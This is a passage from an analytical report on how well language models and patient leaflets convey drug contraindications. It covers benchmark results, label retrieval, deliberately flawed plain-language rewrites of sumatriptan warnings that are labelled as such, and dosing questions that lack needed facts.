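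They then searched for each disease's name in the drug's Wikipedia article, its FDA label (the full prescribing information), and about 40 research abstracts from PubMed. Broader terms did not count, so "diabetes" was not a match for "type 1 diabetes."

| Where the researchers looked | Indications found | Contraindications found |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
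| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% |
| Whole FDA label (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% |

For the same drug, the odds that Wikipedia or PubMed mentioned an indication were 2.19 times the odds for a contraindication. The search probably did not cause this gap, because half of the PubMed search was for papers about harm. The software found no clear gap between two kinds of benefit, treating a disease and relieving its symptoms.

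The proposed explanation for why language models miss contraindications is that people write more about what a drug treats than about who shouldn't take it. Encyclopedia articles open with the drug's uses, and most clinical papers are about whether a treatment works. Even papers on toxicity seldom list the existing illnesses that make a drug unsafe. For desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant, only the FDA label mentioned angle-closure glaucoma, an eye emergency.

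The study's main example is less convincing. Ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis. Wikipedia, the abstracts and the label all mention this risk, but the software counted it as missing from all three because PrimeKG lists the disease as "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". Mismatches like this help explain why even the FDA labels seemed to contain less than a quarter of the facts.

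Most of PrimeKG's "contraindications" are also precautions or side effects. When four annotators read a sample of the matching sentences about contraindications, they judged 82% to 83% to be warnings, such as that the painkiller ketorolac raises the risk of a heart attack, and 10% to 11% to be outright prohibitions. FDA labels stated indications and contraindications at similar rates only when such warnings were counted. If only outright prohibitions count, the labels stated 18.9% of the indications and 2.2% of the contraindications, and Wikipedia stated 17.2% and 1.1%. So the study is better evidence that ordinary text underrepresents safety information in general than that it underrepresents prohibitions in particular.

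Hospital records also suggest that PrimeKG uses the word "contraindicated" loosely. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, examined 28,582 stays in intensive care. In 29.9%, the patient received a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for an organ problem that showed in their blood tests but not in their coded diagnoses. Some of these may have been mistakes, but doctors probably gave many of the drugs knowingly, as they might when the organ problem is only a precaution.

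### What the models knew from memory

*LABEL* next turned 1,800 facts into multiple-choice questions, 600 each on indications, contraindications and unapproved uses. Each question had five diseases to choose from, so guessing would score 20%. The paper tested five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

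Accuracy on indications, or what a drug treats, rose from 31.5% in the smallest model to 49.8% in the largest. Accuracy on contraindications, or who should avoid a drug, rose only from 22.2% to 27.2%, so even the largest model was still close to guessing.

Missing text may not fully explain why language models miss contraindications. Among the facts that Wikipedia mentioned, the largest model got 84.2% of indications right but only 40.0% of contraindications. Wikipedia mentioned 101 of the 600 indications and 40 of the 600 contraindications. If it had mentioned 101 contraindications too, and the model's accuracy on mentioned and unmentioned ones had not changed, the model's overall score on contraindications would have risen by little more than one percentage point.

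This doesn't refute the explanation, because Wikipedia is a small part of a model's training text. An indication that appears there probably appears in thousands of other places, often in the first sentence, while a contraindication may appear once in a long list. But the developer has not published Qwen's exact training text, so the study shows only a correlation between what people write and what models get right. Researchers could test the link directly with OLMo-2, another model in the study, because its training data are public.

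### What a supplied passage changed

A separate set of 856 harder questions tested whether giving models a passage to read changed their answers. Most of the wrong options were closely related to the right one, and models could also choose "Not enough information to tell". Each model answered once from memory and once with up to 1,800 characters of text from Wikipedia and PubMed. The figures below are averages for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer.

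| Question and passage | From memory | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Indication, passage mentions the disease | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| Contraindication, passage mentions the disease | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| Indication, passage mentions neither the disease nor a broader term | 43.1% | 31.8% |
| Contraindication, passage mentions neither the disease nor a broader term | 17.5% | 8.7% |

The drop in the last two rows is mostly good news, because the models more often chose "Not enough information" when the passage didn't have the information needed to answer.

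*LABEL* concludes that models use a written contraindication just as well as a written indication, since a passage that mentioned the disease raised accuracy by 14.2 points on contraindication questions and 11.1 points on indication questions. But even with such a passage, accuracy on the two kinds of question was 42 points apart, and the models chose "Not enough information" for about 42% of the contraindication questions. Some of those choices may have been sensible, because the questions asked which patients "must not" have the drug, and many of the passages probably warned only that it could cause or worsen the disease.

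### Sending safety questions to the label

The study proposes sorting questions by type. Software would use general text to answer questions about what a drug treats, and the FDA label to answer questions about safety. The researchers tested this on 346 of the contraindication questions, using the same three models.

| Contraindication questions | Number | With Wikipedia and PubMed | With the FDA label | Change |
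|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label mentions the condition | 135 | 40.0% | 55.8% | +15.8 points |
| Label does not mention it | 211 | 17.1% | 12.2% | −4.9 points |
| All | 346 | 26.0% | 29.2% | +3.2 points |

The 15.8-point gain therefore applies to 39% of the questions. Across all the questions, the confidence interval runs from −0.4 to +6.6 points, so looking up the label may not have helped overall. It also made answers about indications worse, which is why the researchers would not look up the label for every question.

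When the label doesn't mention a condition, the study recommends that the software decline to answer and tell the user which source it checked. That is better than guessing, but a patient could still read "the label doesn't mention your condition" as permission to take the drug. The drug might be safe for them, but it may also be that nobody has studied the combination or that the label uses a different word for the illness.

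The researchers told the software which questions were about safety and cut each passage around mentions of the correct answer. The software wouldn't have either kind of help in real use. Cutting the passages this way matters more when someone asks only whether ciprofloxacin is safe than when someone asks "Can I take ciprofloxacin if I have myasthenia gravis?", because the software can search the label for an illness named in the question.

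Software that uses this design has to search the whole label, because the "Contraindications" section contained only 2.6% of PrimeKG's contraindications, compared with 22.9% for the full text. But searching the whole label also returns more warnings that don't apply to the drug. A search for tretinoin, a skin treatment, returned the label of a gel that also contains the antibiotic clindamycin. That label's warning about bowel disease came from the clindamycin.

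### A system that searches a list of contraindications

An official list of contraindications avoids some of these problems. Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, built a system on South Korea's Drug Utilization Review data, which list medicines that are contraindicated in pregnancy, at certain ages or with another medicine. When a user asks a question, the system searches for entries by meaning and by exact words. It merges and ranks the results, then gives the best matches to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which writes the answer.

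The test had 300 questions in Korean, such as whether a pregnant woman could take a certain brand of tablet. Half were about a contraindicated medicine or pair of medicines.

| Type of question | GPT-4o mini alone | With retrieval | Contraindications missed with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 52% | 94% | 5 of 50 |
| Child's age | 50% | 92% | 6 of 50 |
| Two medicines together | 51% | 79% | 21 of 50 |

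The abstract gives different figures with retrieval (87% for pregnancy, 94% for age and 89% for two medicines together), but the detailed counts fit the table.

GPT-4o mini alone did no better than chance, but its errors were probably more often false alarms than missed contraindications. Its F1 scores, which penalise both kinds of error, were 0.67 to 0.68, about what it would have got by calling every medicine contraindicated. It may not have recognised many of the Korean brand names.

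With retrieval, the system raised few false alarms, unlike the model alone, but called 21 of the 50 contraindicated pairs safe. Its database contained only contraindications, so when the search found nothing, the model generally concluded that the medicine was not contraindicated. The contraindicated pairs came from that same database, so the search had missed information that was there. For a patient who would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, a wrong "yes" from this system could be worse than an unnecessary "no" from the model alone.

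The system also doesn't check for contraindications due to illnesses, such as ulcers or kidney disease, which Schechner and colleagues found to be by far the most common kind.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models have also done badly. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,725 contraindications in a database and used it to generate 1,063 simulated consultations, each with a patient who had a contraindication. After reading each consultation, a model chose among three medicines: one that didn't treat the problem, one that treated it but was contraindicated for this patient, and one that was both effective and safe, so guessing would score 33%.

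DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, scored highest, at 59.3%. GPT-4 scored 42.9%, and the average for eight models was 44.2%. On another 1,380 consultations about drug interactions, the average was 28.2%, which is below chance and suggests that the models often picked the effective but unsafe medicine.

Errors in the answer key may partly explain these scores. Zhao and colleagues treated an alternative medicine as safe if their database did not list the relevant contraindication, so any gap in the database could make an unsafe medicine count as correct. They used GPT-4 to screen the cases and don't report a full review by clinicians. Oddly, Llama 3.1 scored lower with 70 billion parameters (34.0%) than with 8 billion (44.6%).

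More recent models do better. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 87.7% of the ordinary questions correctly, GPT-5.2 answered 78.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 74.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the models in the label test, answered 44.4% correctly. The near-chance scores in *LABEL* are therefore a poor guide to how well a leading chatbot answers questions about familiar contraindications.

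Leading models still do much better when they have the label's text. For *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA staff to create more than 17,000 questions about 700 FDA labels. The questions cover the whole label, including how food affects absorption, so they don't isolate contraindications. The results below are for factual questions answerable from a single section of the label.

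| Model | From memory | With the whole label | With only the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2% | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 54.1% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.9% | 56.2% | 79.4% |

With the right passage, the small model did almost as well as the leading ones. Finding that passage was the hard part, and accuracy fell as labels got longer. The best search method Xiong and colleagues tried ranked the right passage first for 58% of these questions and in the top ten for 81%. The models' true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because an AI grader compared each answer with a short reference answer and could mark down a fuller one. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and may search long documents better.

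A lookup can be nearly perfect when the answer is a single database entry. In *Searching the druggable genome using large language models*, GPT-5 scored 0.99 out of 1 at classifying drugs by attributes such as FDA approval when it could query a drug database, and 0.75 when it could not. The answers used for scoring came from the same database, so a high score with the lookup was to be expected.

### Applying the rule to a patient

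A contraindication is harder to look up than an approval date because the answer also depends on the patient. Du and colleagues wrote questions that required both a drug fact and a patient's records, and a model given only one of the two did not score far above chance. When they removed or scrambled the drug facts, accuracy in choosing among five candidates fell from 57.5% to between 18.5% and 29.9%, compared with 20% for guessing.

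Models can still answer wrongly when they have both pieces of information. One question in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* used a rule that older adults need less tramadol, a painkiller, if their kidney function is below 30 on a standard measure. A medical model called Lingshu-32B noted that the patient's was 52 and wrote that no dose needed reducing, but then chose tramadol anyway because of a general concern about kidneys. A label lookup would supply the number 30, but Lingshu-32B already had the patient's number and didn't act on it. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 28 models, answered both versions of a question correctly in only 48.3% of the pairs.

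Training can improve this step. Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuardBench*, found that open models not trained for the task judged prescriptions about as accurately without the patient's details as with them. They then trained models to check for 17 kinds of risk, such as allergy and age, and to write down the evidence for each before giving a verdict. A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on medicines not in its training examples rose from 84.1% to 94.5%, and the share of safe prescriptions it wrongly flagged fell from 15.0% to 7.2%. The test supplied 20 organized facts about each invented patient, far more than most people type into a chatbot.

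### Understanding the retrieved sentence

Retrieval mainly helps with finding the warning, the first of the five steps from warning to action. The reader still has to do the other four.

Some of the Korean system's reference answers would still be hard for patients to interpret. One advises against combining two medicines because of "myopathy and rhabdomyolysis". A reader can follow the advice without knowing that both words refer to muscle damage, but someone who has already taken the two together might not recognise aching legs as a reason to call a doctor. Another lists a medicine as "Contraindication Level 2" in pregnancy and "generally contraindicated". A pregnant woman has to work out whether level 2 is more or less serious than level 1, and whether "generally" allows an exception in her case.

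A retrieved passage can also lose its heading, which matters for FDA labels because they contain many bare lists of illnesses. The annotators in *LABEL* disagreed about some of these lists, such as "Kidney or liver problems" for the stomach drug rabeprazole. Patients would probably find them even harder to interpret, since many of the people Amoozegar and colleagues tested mistook precautions for side effects when reading ordinary drug websites.

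A model can avoid professional language by retrieving the leaflet written for patients. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* describes an app in which GPT-4o may answer only from the package leaflet. The leaflet's wording is plainer, but the Swedish patients who did badly on contraindications were also reading leaflets.

The other way is to have the model reword what it finds, which can introduce new omissions. A review, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, warns that AI summaries of drug labels need careful checking for lost safety information. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, retrieval raised a small Llama model's average rating for completeness from 4.94 to 5.94, and for clarity from 4.94 to 5.77. ChatGPT-4.0 scored higher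 on both without retrieval. These ratings are opinions, and a patient might disagree about whether the instructions were clear.

Bang and colleagues say they built their system partly because patients often misread contraindications. They graded its explanations by checking for the right medical keywords, so an answer containing "rhabdomyolysis" could get full marks even if a patient wouldn't understand it. Their planned usability studies are with health professionals.

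## What is lost when a model puts a contraindication into plain language

Even when a language model finds the right contraindication, rewording it for patients can change who the warning covers or what they should do. Sumatriptan, a migraine medicine that narrows blood vessels, is a useful example because its US label includes both prescribing information and an approved text for patients.

Preferred Pharmaceuticals' *Sumatriptan tablets, for oral use* (2025), the label for a generic version, lists ten contraindications. The table compares some of them with the patient text. The last column contains rewrites written for this report, each with a deliberate error. No chatbot or company wrote them.

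| Error | Text for prescribers | Approved text for patients | Invented rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition softened to a caution | "History of stroke" | Do not take if you have "had a stroke" | Talk to your doctor about sumatriptan if you have had a stroke. |
| Severity limit dropped | "Severe hepatic impairment" | Do not take if you have "severe liver problems" | Do not take sumatriptan if you have liver problems. |
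| Named condition made vague | "hemiplegic or basilar migraine" | Do not take if you have "hemiplegic migraines or basilar migraines" | Do not take sumatriptan if you get an unusual kind of migraine. |
| Time limit lost | Use of a similar drug "within 24 hours" | Do not take if you have taken a listed drug "in the last 24 hours" | Do not take sumatriptan together with a similar drug. |
| Contraindication presented as a side effect | "Uncontrolled hypertension" | Do not take if you have "uncontrolled high blood pressure" | Sumatriptan can raise your blood pressure. |

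Each error could lead to a different wrong decision. A man who had a stroke two years ago may still have sumatriptan in a drawer. If he gets a migraine on a Sunday and reads that he should talk to his doctor, he might take a tablet and mention it at his next appointment, even though under the official wording he shouldn't take it at all.

Dropping "severe" causes the opposite mistake. A woman with mild liver disease might give up a medicine that works for her, even though the label allows single doses of up to 50 mg if treatment seems advisable.

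Hemiplegic migraine can leave someone unable to move one side of the body. A woman who has had these attacks since her teens, and whose mother had them too, may not think of them as unusual, so she takes the tablet.

Someone who took rizatriptan at breakfast might take sumatriptan, a related migraine drug, in the evening because that doesn't seem like taking them "together". Both drugs can tighten blood vessels, and their effects may add up.

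The blood pressure rewrite turns a reason not to take the drug into something to watch for after taking it. Amoozegar and colleagues found that many of the website readers they tested misread precautions in the same way. A man whose blood pressure is still high despite treatment might take the tablet and plan to check his pressure later.

A reviewer looking only for false statements might object to the liver rewrite, because it is stricter than the label. The other four rewrites are true but incomplete.

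### Gaps in the approved patient text

The approved text handles those five warnings well but has similar problems elsewhere. Sumatriptan is contraindicated for anyone who takes an MAO-A inhibitor, a type of antidepressant, or has taken one in the past two weeks. According to GSK's *Imitrex (sumatriptan) tablets, for oral use*, the label for the original brand, these drugs increase the body's exposure to sumatriptan sevenfold.

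Yet MAO-A inhibitors don't appear under "Do not take" in either company's patient text. Further down, patients read that they should tell their healthcare provider if they take any of four kinds of antidepressant. One is monoamine oxidase inhibitors (MAOIs), the wider group that includes MAO-A inhibitors. The other three call only for caution. The patient text therefore softens a prohibition and omits its time limit, so someone who stopped an MAOI last week could truthfully say that they don't take one.

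This may do little harm if the patient reports every medicine and the doctor knows the two-week rule. But people keep sumatriptan at home for their next attack, so if a psychiatrist prescribes an MAOI six months later and nobody checks the combination, the patient may have only the leaflet to rely on.

Ischemic bowel disease, in which the bowel gets too little blood, is not named under "Do not take" either. The patient text mentions poor blood flow to the bowel as a possible side effect, but a patient who already has the disease would need to recognise it as one of the "problems with your blood circulation" listed there. The list of migraine drugs to avoid for 24 hours also leaves out zolmitriptan, although the prescribing information covers the whole drug family. The patient text does advise patients to ask if they are unsure.

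Other changes make a warning stricter. GSK advises prescribers to examine the heart of a new patient who has several risk factors, such as smoking, diabetes and obesity. In the patient text, the drug is "not for people with risk factors for heart disease" unless an examination shows no problem, and the text doesn't specify how many risk factors count. An overweight 30-year-old with no other risk factor could conclude that the doctor made a mistake by prescribing it.

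A model that answers only from this patient text can't supply the two-week rule, while one that answers from the prescribing information has to reword the rule itself.

### How patient texts differ from prescriber texts

Nobody seems to have counted how often official patient texts lose part of a contraindication, but a new collection of US drug labels would make this easier. In *PlainPairs*, Kraishan (2026) started with the 264,748 labels in a public FDA file from 13 November 2026 and kept the 35,177 prescription labels that came with a Medication Guide or an older type of patient leaflet. Many companies copy the same wording, so these labels contain only 21,416 distinct patient texts.

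A rule-based program, not a language model, split each guide or leaflet into passages at its standard headings. It then matched the passages to prescriber sections on the same subject, such as "who should not take" with "Contraindications". It also scored how similar their vocabulary was, giving more weight to rarer words. This produced 250,829 pairings of a patient passage with prescriber sections.

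Kraishan checked 100 pairs by hand, ten for each type of heading. Nine of the ten contraindication pairs covered the same topic, and the other partly did. Of the ten pairs on what to tell a doctor before taking the medicine, seven partly matched and three didn't match at all. Sumatriptan's leaflet puts a weaker version of the MAOI rule under that heading. A researcher could therefore use the pairs to find that the rule is missing from "Do not take", but might not discover the weaker version.

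The two kinds of text differ in style, as hoped. The table gives their median reading grades on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text.

| Measure | Medication Guides | Prescriber text |
|---|---|---|
| Reading grade | 8.7 | 16.2 (contraindications section) |
| Sentences that address the reader as "you" | 41.2% | 0.2% |
| Sentences that give a command | 24.7% | 8.2% |
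| Sentences about whom to contact | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| Percentages per 1,000 words | 0.17 | 10.8 |

Sentences about whom to contact are about 15 times as common in Medication Guides. That would be consistent with a habit of turning rules into advice to ask someone, but guides also need such sentences for emergencies and side effects, so the count alone isn't evidence that they soften rules.

Only 59% of the guides have a heading on who should not take the medicine, compared with 90% that have one on the most important information. The other 41% haven't necessarily left out a contraindication, because some medicines have none and a guide can cover the point under another heading.

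The hand check tested whether two passages covered the same topic, not whether the patient version was medically complete, so the collection can't yet be used to measure how common the sumatriptan problems are. Someone could search it for pairs in which "severe" or a number of days appears only in the prescriber version, then have a pharmacist read them.

Kraishan has also designed a test, not yet built, in which a model would rewrite a prescriber section for the public. The test would score the rewrite against the official patient text and a target reading grade. For sumatriptan, a model that kept the two-week rule under "Do not take" might lose marks because its wording would differ from the official patient text, even though it would be more faithful to the prescribing information.

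### Doctors' ratings of AI rewrites

Research on AI simplification has mostly used documents other than drug labels. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2025) used 20 German hospital summaries for heart patients. In May 2024 the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain each one in simple language, once from the whole text and once section by section. Twelve doctors compared the rewrites with the originals, with three rating each summary.

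| Share of ratings that agreed the rewrite was... | From the whole text | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Understandable for patients | 88% | 97% |
| Median length (originals: 287 words) | 382 words | 866 words |

Each percentage comes from 60 ratings. The 80% for correctness means that in 12 ratings the doctor didn't agree that the summary was correct. Some of those ratings may have been neutral, and the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the summaries contained errors. Rewriting section by section seemed to make the text more complete, but the gain narrowly missed statistical significance, and the result was three times as long as the original.

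The doctors' comments describe errors like those in the sumatriptan rewrites. GPT-4o wrote that two blood vessels were currently blocked when they had been blocked only in the past. Rust and colleagues suspect this happened because they had removed dates to protect privacy. A model that made the same mistake in a drug warning could change "if you have ever had" to "if you have", or leave out a two-week limit.

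Another rewrite described atrial flutter, a specific heart rhythm disorder, as "a different heartbeat", which one doctor found too superficial. A patient who knows the condition only by that phrase may later fail to recognise "atrial flutter" in a list of contraindications. GPT-4o also left drug doses out of some rewrites, but only when it worked from the whole text at once. So a small change in the instructions can affect which safety details it keeps.

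The doctors were guessing what patients would understand. In *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies, none of which tested whether lay people understood the simplified text either. All 31 used readability formulas, which mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so "take" and "do not take" get almost the same score.

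Experts didn't always find text with better readability scores understandable. In the few studies that reported readability, accuracy and understandability together, GPT-4 improved readability in all nine analyses and made no detected factual errors in six, but experts judged the text understandable in only three of six.

Krenn and colleagues report accuracy of 48% to 100% across the studies. The 48% figure probably understates the accuracy of the rewrites, because it comes from ratings of accuracy or suitability in a study that found at most 14% of the outputs inaccurate. Some studies, however, may have overstated accuracy. Several used software that compares the overall meaning of two texts, and it often rated the original and the rewrite as nearly identical. Such a comparison could easily miss the loss of the word "severe" from an otherwise faithful page.

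### Why feeling informed is a weak measure

Two randomised experiments showed simplified text to lay people. Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, recruited 1,000 people through a Korean online panel. Half had symptoms of insomnia and half smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Each person read about a digital therapy (treatment delivered by software) for their problem, in either the manufacturer's wording or a GPT-4o rewrite that three psychiatrists had checked. Participants rated their understanding of the therapy from 0 to 4 before and after reading.

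| Average rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia, manufacturer's text | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Insomnia, GPT-4o rewrite | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Smoking, manufacturer's text | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Smoking, GPT-4o rewrite | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The manufacturers' texts barely changed how informed people felt, while the rewrites raised the average by about a quarter to a third of a point. The language may not explain all of the difference, since the rewrites also had bold type and clearer paragraphs and the originals were plain text. The study did not test knowledge, and Seo and colleagues warn that feeling confident about health information may differ from understanding it.

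Whether readers feel they have understood is at least a useful first measure of a general description of a therapy, because people who feel lost may stop reading. It is a much weaker measure for a contraindication, because the errors that make a warning unsafe can also make it easier to read. "Do not take sumatriptan together with a similar drug" is simpler than a sentence that gives a 24-hour limit and names the drugs, and a reader who never sees the limit has no reason to feel less informed.

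Most readers also don't have the condition that a warning is about. If five of 250 readers had a contraindication, and a bad rewrite left each of them a full point less sure of what to do, the group's average would fall by only 0.02. It might not fall at all, since those five could misread the warning and feel quite certain. The survey and test of Medication Guides described earlier also suggest that people can find a text easy and still misunderstand much of it.

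A better test would be a self-selection study like the one HRA Pharma ran for Opill with breast cancer patients. No such study seems to have used an AI rewrite.

### Scoring risky wording

Tests with patients are slow, so researchers have also looked for ways to score a model's wording automatically. In February 2026, Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed searching answers for phrases in six categories:

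- instructions to start, stop or change a treatment
- contraindications and other prohibitions
- doses
- advice on how urgently to seek care
- high-risk medicines such as insulin
- overconfident claims

Doshi weighted each phrase by hand according to how much harm it might do. The score is the sum of the weights of the phrases found, divided by 1 + log(1 + *n*), where *n* is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words). The division keeps answers from scoring high just because they are long. A second measure compares the answer with the question, to pick out risky advice that has little to do with what the patient asked.

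The method doesn't assess whether advice is correct, so a true contraindication raises the risk score just as an invented one does, and leaving out a true one lowers it. In a test with 200 made-up patient questions, contraindication phrases appeared in 27.5% of answers from the smallest of three old Google models and 3% of answers from the largest. Those figures don't show whether the smallest model gave more useful warnings or more nonsense.

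The October version, *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026), replaced the phrase search with three AI judges, who rated each category from 0 to 5 according to the harm that could follow if the patient acted on the answer. The test covered six small models and 200 real patient questions. On the 300 answers that were also scored for factual error, the harm and error scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.065). This supports both papers' main argument that checking facts alone can miss dangerous advice.

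Neither version would reliably catch the five sumatriptan errors, and the October version could favour some of them. Its contraindication category covers only statements that two drugs should not be combined. Eight of sumatriptan's ten contraindications concern an illness or an allergy, so they fall outside it. For the two that concern other drugs, a hedged warning gets a lower severity rating than a firm one, so softening "do not take" to "ask before taking" would make the answer look safer.

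One published example shows the same problem with urgent care. A patient asked whether a migraine could last for days. One model answered that a migraine lasting more than 72 hours is an emergency, and the judges rated this answer 3.7 for urgency. Another model left out the emergency advice and got 0. Doshi recognises that the omission could delay care, but a reader couldn't tell this from the low score alone.

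For each category in the October paper, Doshi looked for evidence that factually accurate wording could still harm patients. The closest evidence he found for contraindications was that clinicians override more than 90% of computer alerts about drug interactions, and he wrote that "patient-facing evidence is a research gap". That is a reasonable description of the evidence on harm from warnings about combining drugs, but the Swedish leaflet study and the research on Opill did examine how patients read contraindications. The AI judges don't fill the gap either, because no patient read the answers.

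A score for rewritten contraindications would have to start from the original text. For each contraindication listed there, a reviewer or a model could check that the rewrite covers the same people, still forbids use, keeps any limit on severity or time, and presents the condition as a reason not to start the drug. A contraindication missing from the rewrite would count against it, much as a missing action counts as an error in *First, do NOHARM*.

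### Why the technical wording isn't a safe default

Having a chatbot quote the prescribing information word for word would prevent rewording errors, but many patients couldn't use the answer. The median contraindications section in Kraishan's collection is written at about the reading level of a final-year university student. Readability formulas overestimate the difficulty of some medical texts, because a patient may know the long name of their own disease, but they can also underestimate the difficulty of short terms the reader doesn't know.

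Sumatriptan's prescribing information rules out taking it within 24 hours of any other "5-HT1 agonist". A woman who takes Maxalt, a brand of rizatriptan, is unlikely to know that this includes her tablets. The patient text lists Maxalt by name, so the plain version is safer for her, even though its list omits another drug in the same family.

Technical wording isn't always more exact. A patient learns no more from "severe hepatic impairment" than from "severe liver problems".

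Whether the plain-language version or the original is safer overall depends on how often rewrites lose something important and how often patients don't understand the original. Nobody seems to have measured both for the same contraindications. The answer may also vary by warning. Rewording "5-HT1 agonist" could prevent many mistakes, while rewording "had a stroke" would help little because most people already understand it.

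A plain-language warning can also include the technical term. The sumatriptan leaflet describes narrowed blood vessels in the legs, arms, stomach or kidneys, then adds "peripheral vascular disease" in brackets. A patient can recognise the condition from the description or match the name to a hospital letter. One doctor in the discharge summary study doubted that translating technical terms would be enough without some explanation.

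The missing MAOI warning could use the same approach: "Do not take sumatriptan if you take an MAO-A inhibitor (a type of antidepressant), or if you stopped taking one less than two weeks ago." This sentence, also written for this report, keeps the prohibition, the name of the drug class and the time limit. Patients would still have to know whether their antidepressant is an MAO-A inhibitor, so the warning would also need a list of drug names.

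## What users leave out of a question and what chatbots fail to ask

Even a well-worded contraindication warning depends on facts about the patient, and a chatbot usually has only what the user types. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" It replies that most adults can take a 200 mg tablet every four to six hours, or two if one doesn't help, up to six tablets a day. She asks if it matters that she has just had a coffee, the chatbot says it doesn't, and she takes a tablet.

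That advice is right for most adults. It would be wrong if she were seven months pregnant, because ibuprofen can harm a baby late in pregnancy. It could also be wrong if she had once had a bleeding ulcer or was taking a blood thinner, since ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely. She mentioned the coffee because it was on her mind, but she might not mention an ulcer that healed years ago or a blood thinner she thinks of as her heart tablet. A pharmacist at the counter might notice the pregnancy and ask about the rest.

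Adding the missing warnings would help, but she would still have to see that one applied to her. The chatbot could also have asked.

Real questions can include just as little detail. One of the 200 patient questions in Doshi's test is "How many pills of ibuprofen can I take?" In the notes on this question, Doshi mentions only the risk of giving a dose, not the possibility that this person shouldn't take ibuprofen at all.

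### Dosing questions with a fact missing

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect that a question lacks a fact they need. Its benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions about adult doses of ibuprofen and acetaminophen. The researchers took 145 from Reddit posts, adapted 77 from public datasets and wrote the other eight. Two annotators applied the limits on US Drug Facts labels and answered "yes" to 74 questions and "no" to 114. They marked the other 42 "ambiguous" because a necessary fact was missing or the question needed a clinician's judgement. In one of these, someone wanted another 500 mg of acetaminophen because the first 500 mg hadn't worked well enough, but didn't say when they had taken it.

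Eight models answered each question five times, and the researchers counted each model's most common answer. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and three came from OpenAI. Accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%. The models wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. The table shows results for the OpenAI models, including the newest one's results when it also received a checklist or a sheet of facts from the drug labels.

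| Model and what it received | Correct overall | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, question only | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, question only | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, question only | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, with checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, with drug facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
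| GPT-5.6-terra, with both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

GPT-4o-mini recognised only four of the 42 ambiguous questions as ambiguous, while GPT-5.6-terra recognised 33. But GPT-5.6-terra's overall score was no better, largely because it was too cautious. It approved 17 of the 114 prohibited doses and rejected 55, and presumably said it couldn't tell for most of the rest. That answer is safer than a wrong "yes", but it may not help someone in pain much.

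The checklist required models to check tablet strength, earlier doses, timing and the 24-hour total, and to look for missing information. It reduced false approvals in all eight models. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses but got only 31 of the 188 answerable questions right.

Giving the models drug facts raised accuracy in all eight, but made six of them worse at recognising ambiguous questions. This is a concern for systems that look up drug labels, because a model that has the right rule may be more likely to apply it without the necessary information about the patient.

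Repeating a question would seldom have exposed an error. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer 93.6% of the time, and the models' stated confidence was only slightly higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Some of the false approvals may be less dangerous than they sound, because a dose above the 3,000 mg daily limit on the Extra Strength Tylenol label can still be within the general maximum of 4,000 mg.

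DoseBench tests doses and timing, not contraindications, and its annotators made the same assumption as the chatbot in the ibuprofen example. One woman asked whether she could take 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol at once. The answer key lists "yes" because the amount matches the label, although she didn't say whether she had liver disease. Without a rule like this, almost every question would have been ambiguous. But a model could get a perfect score on DoseBench and still approve ibuprofen for a pregnant woman.

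### When the public asks the questions

The models in DoseBench had to choose an answer and could not ask for more information. In a real conversation the user can add facts, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that people did worse with a chatbot than the chatbot did alone.

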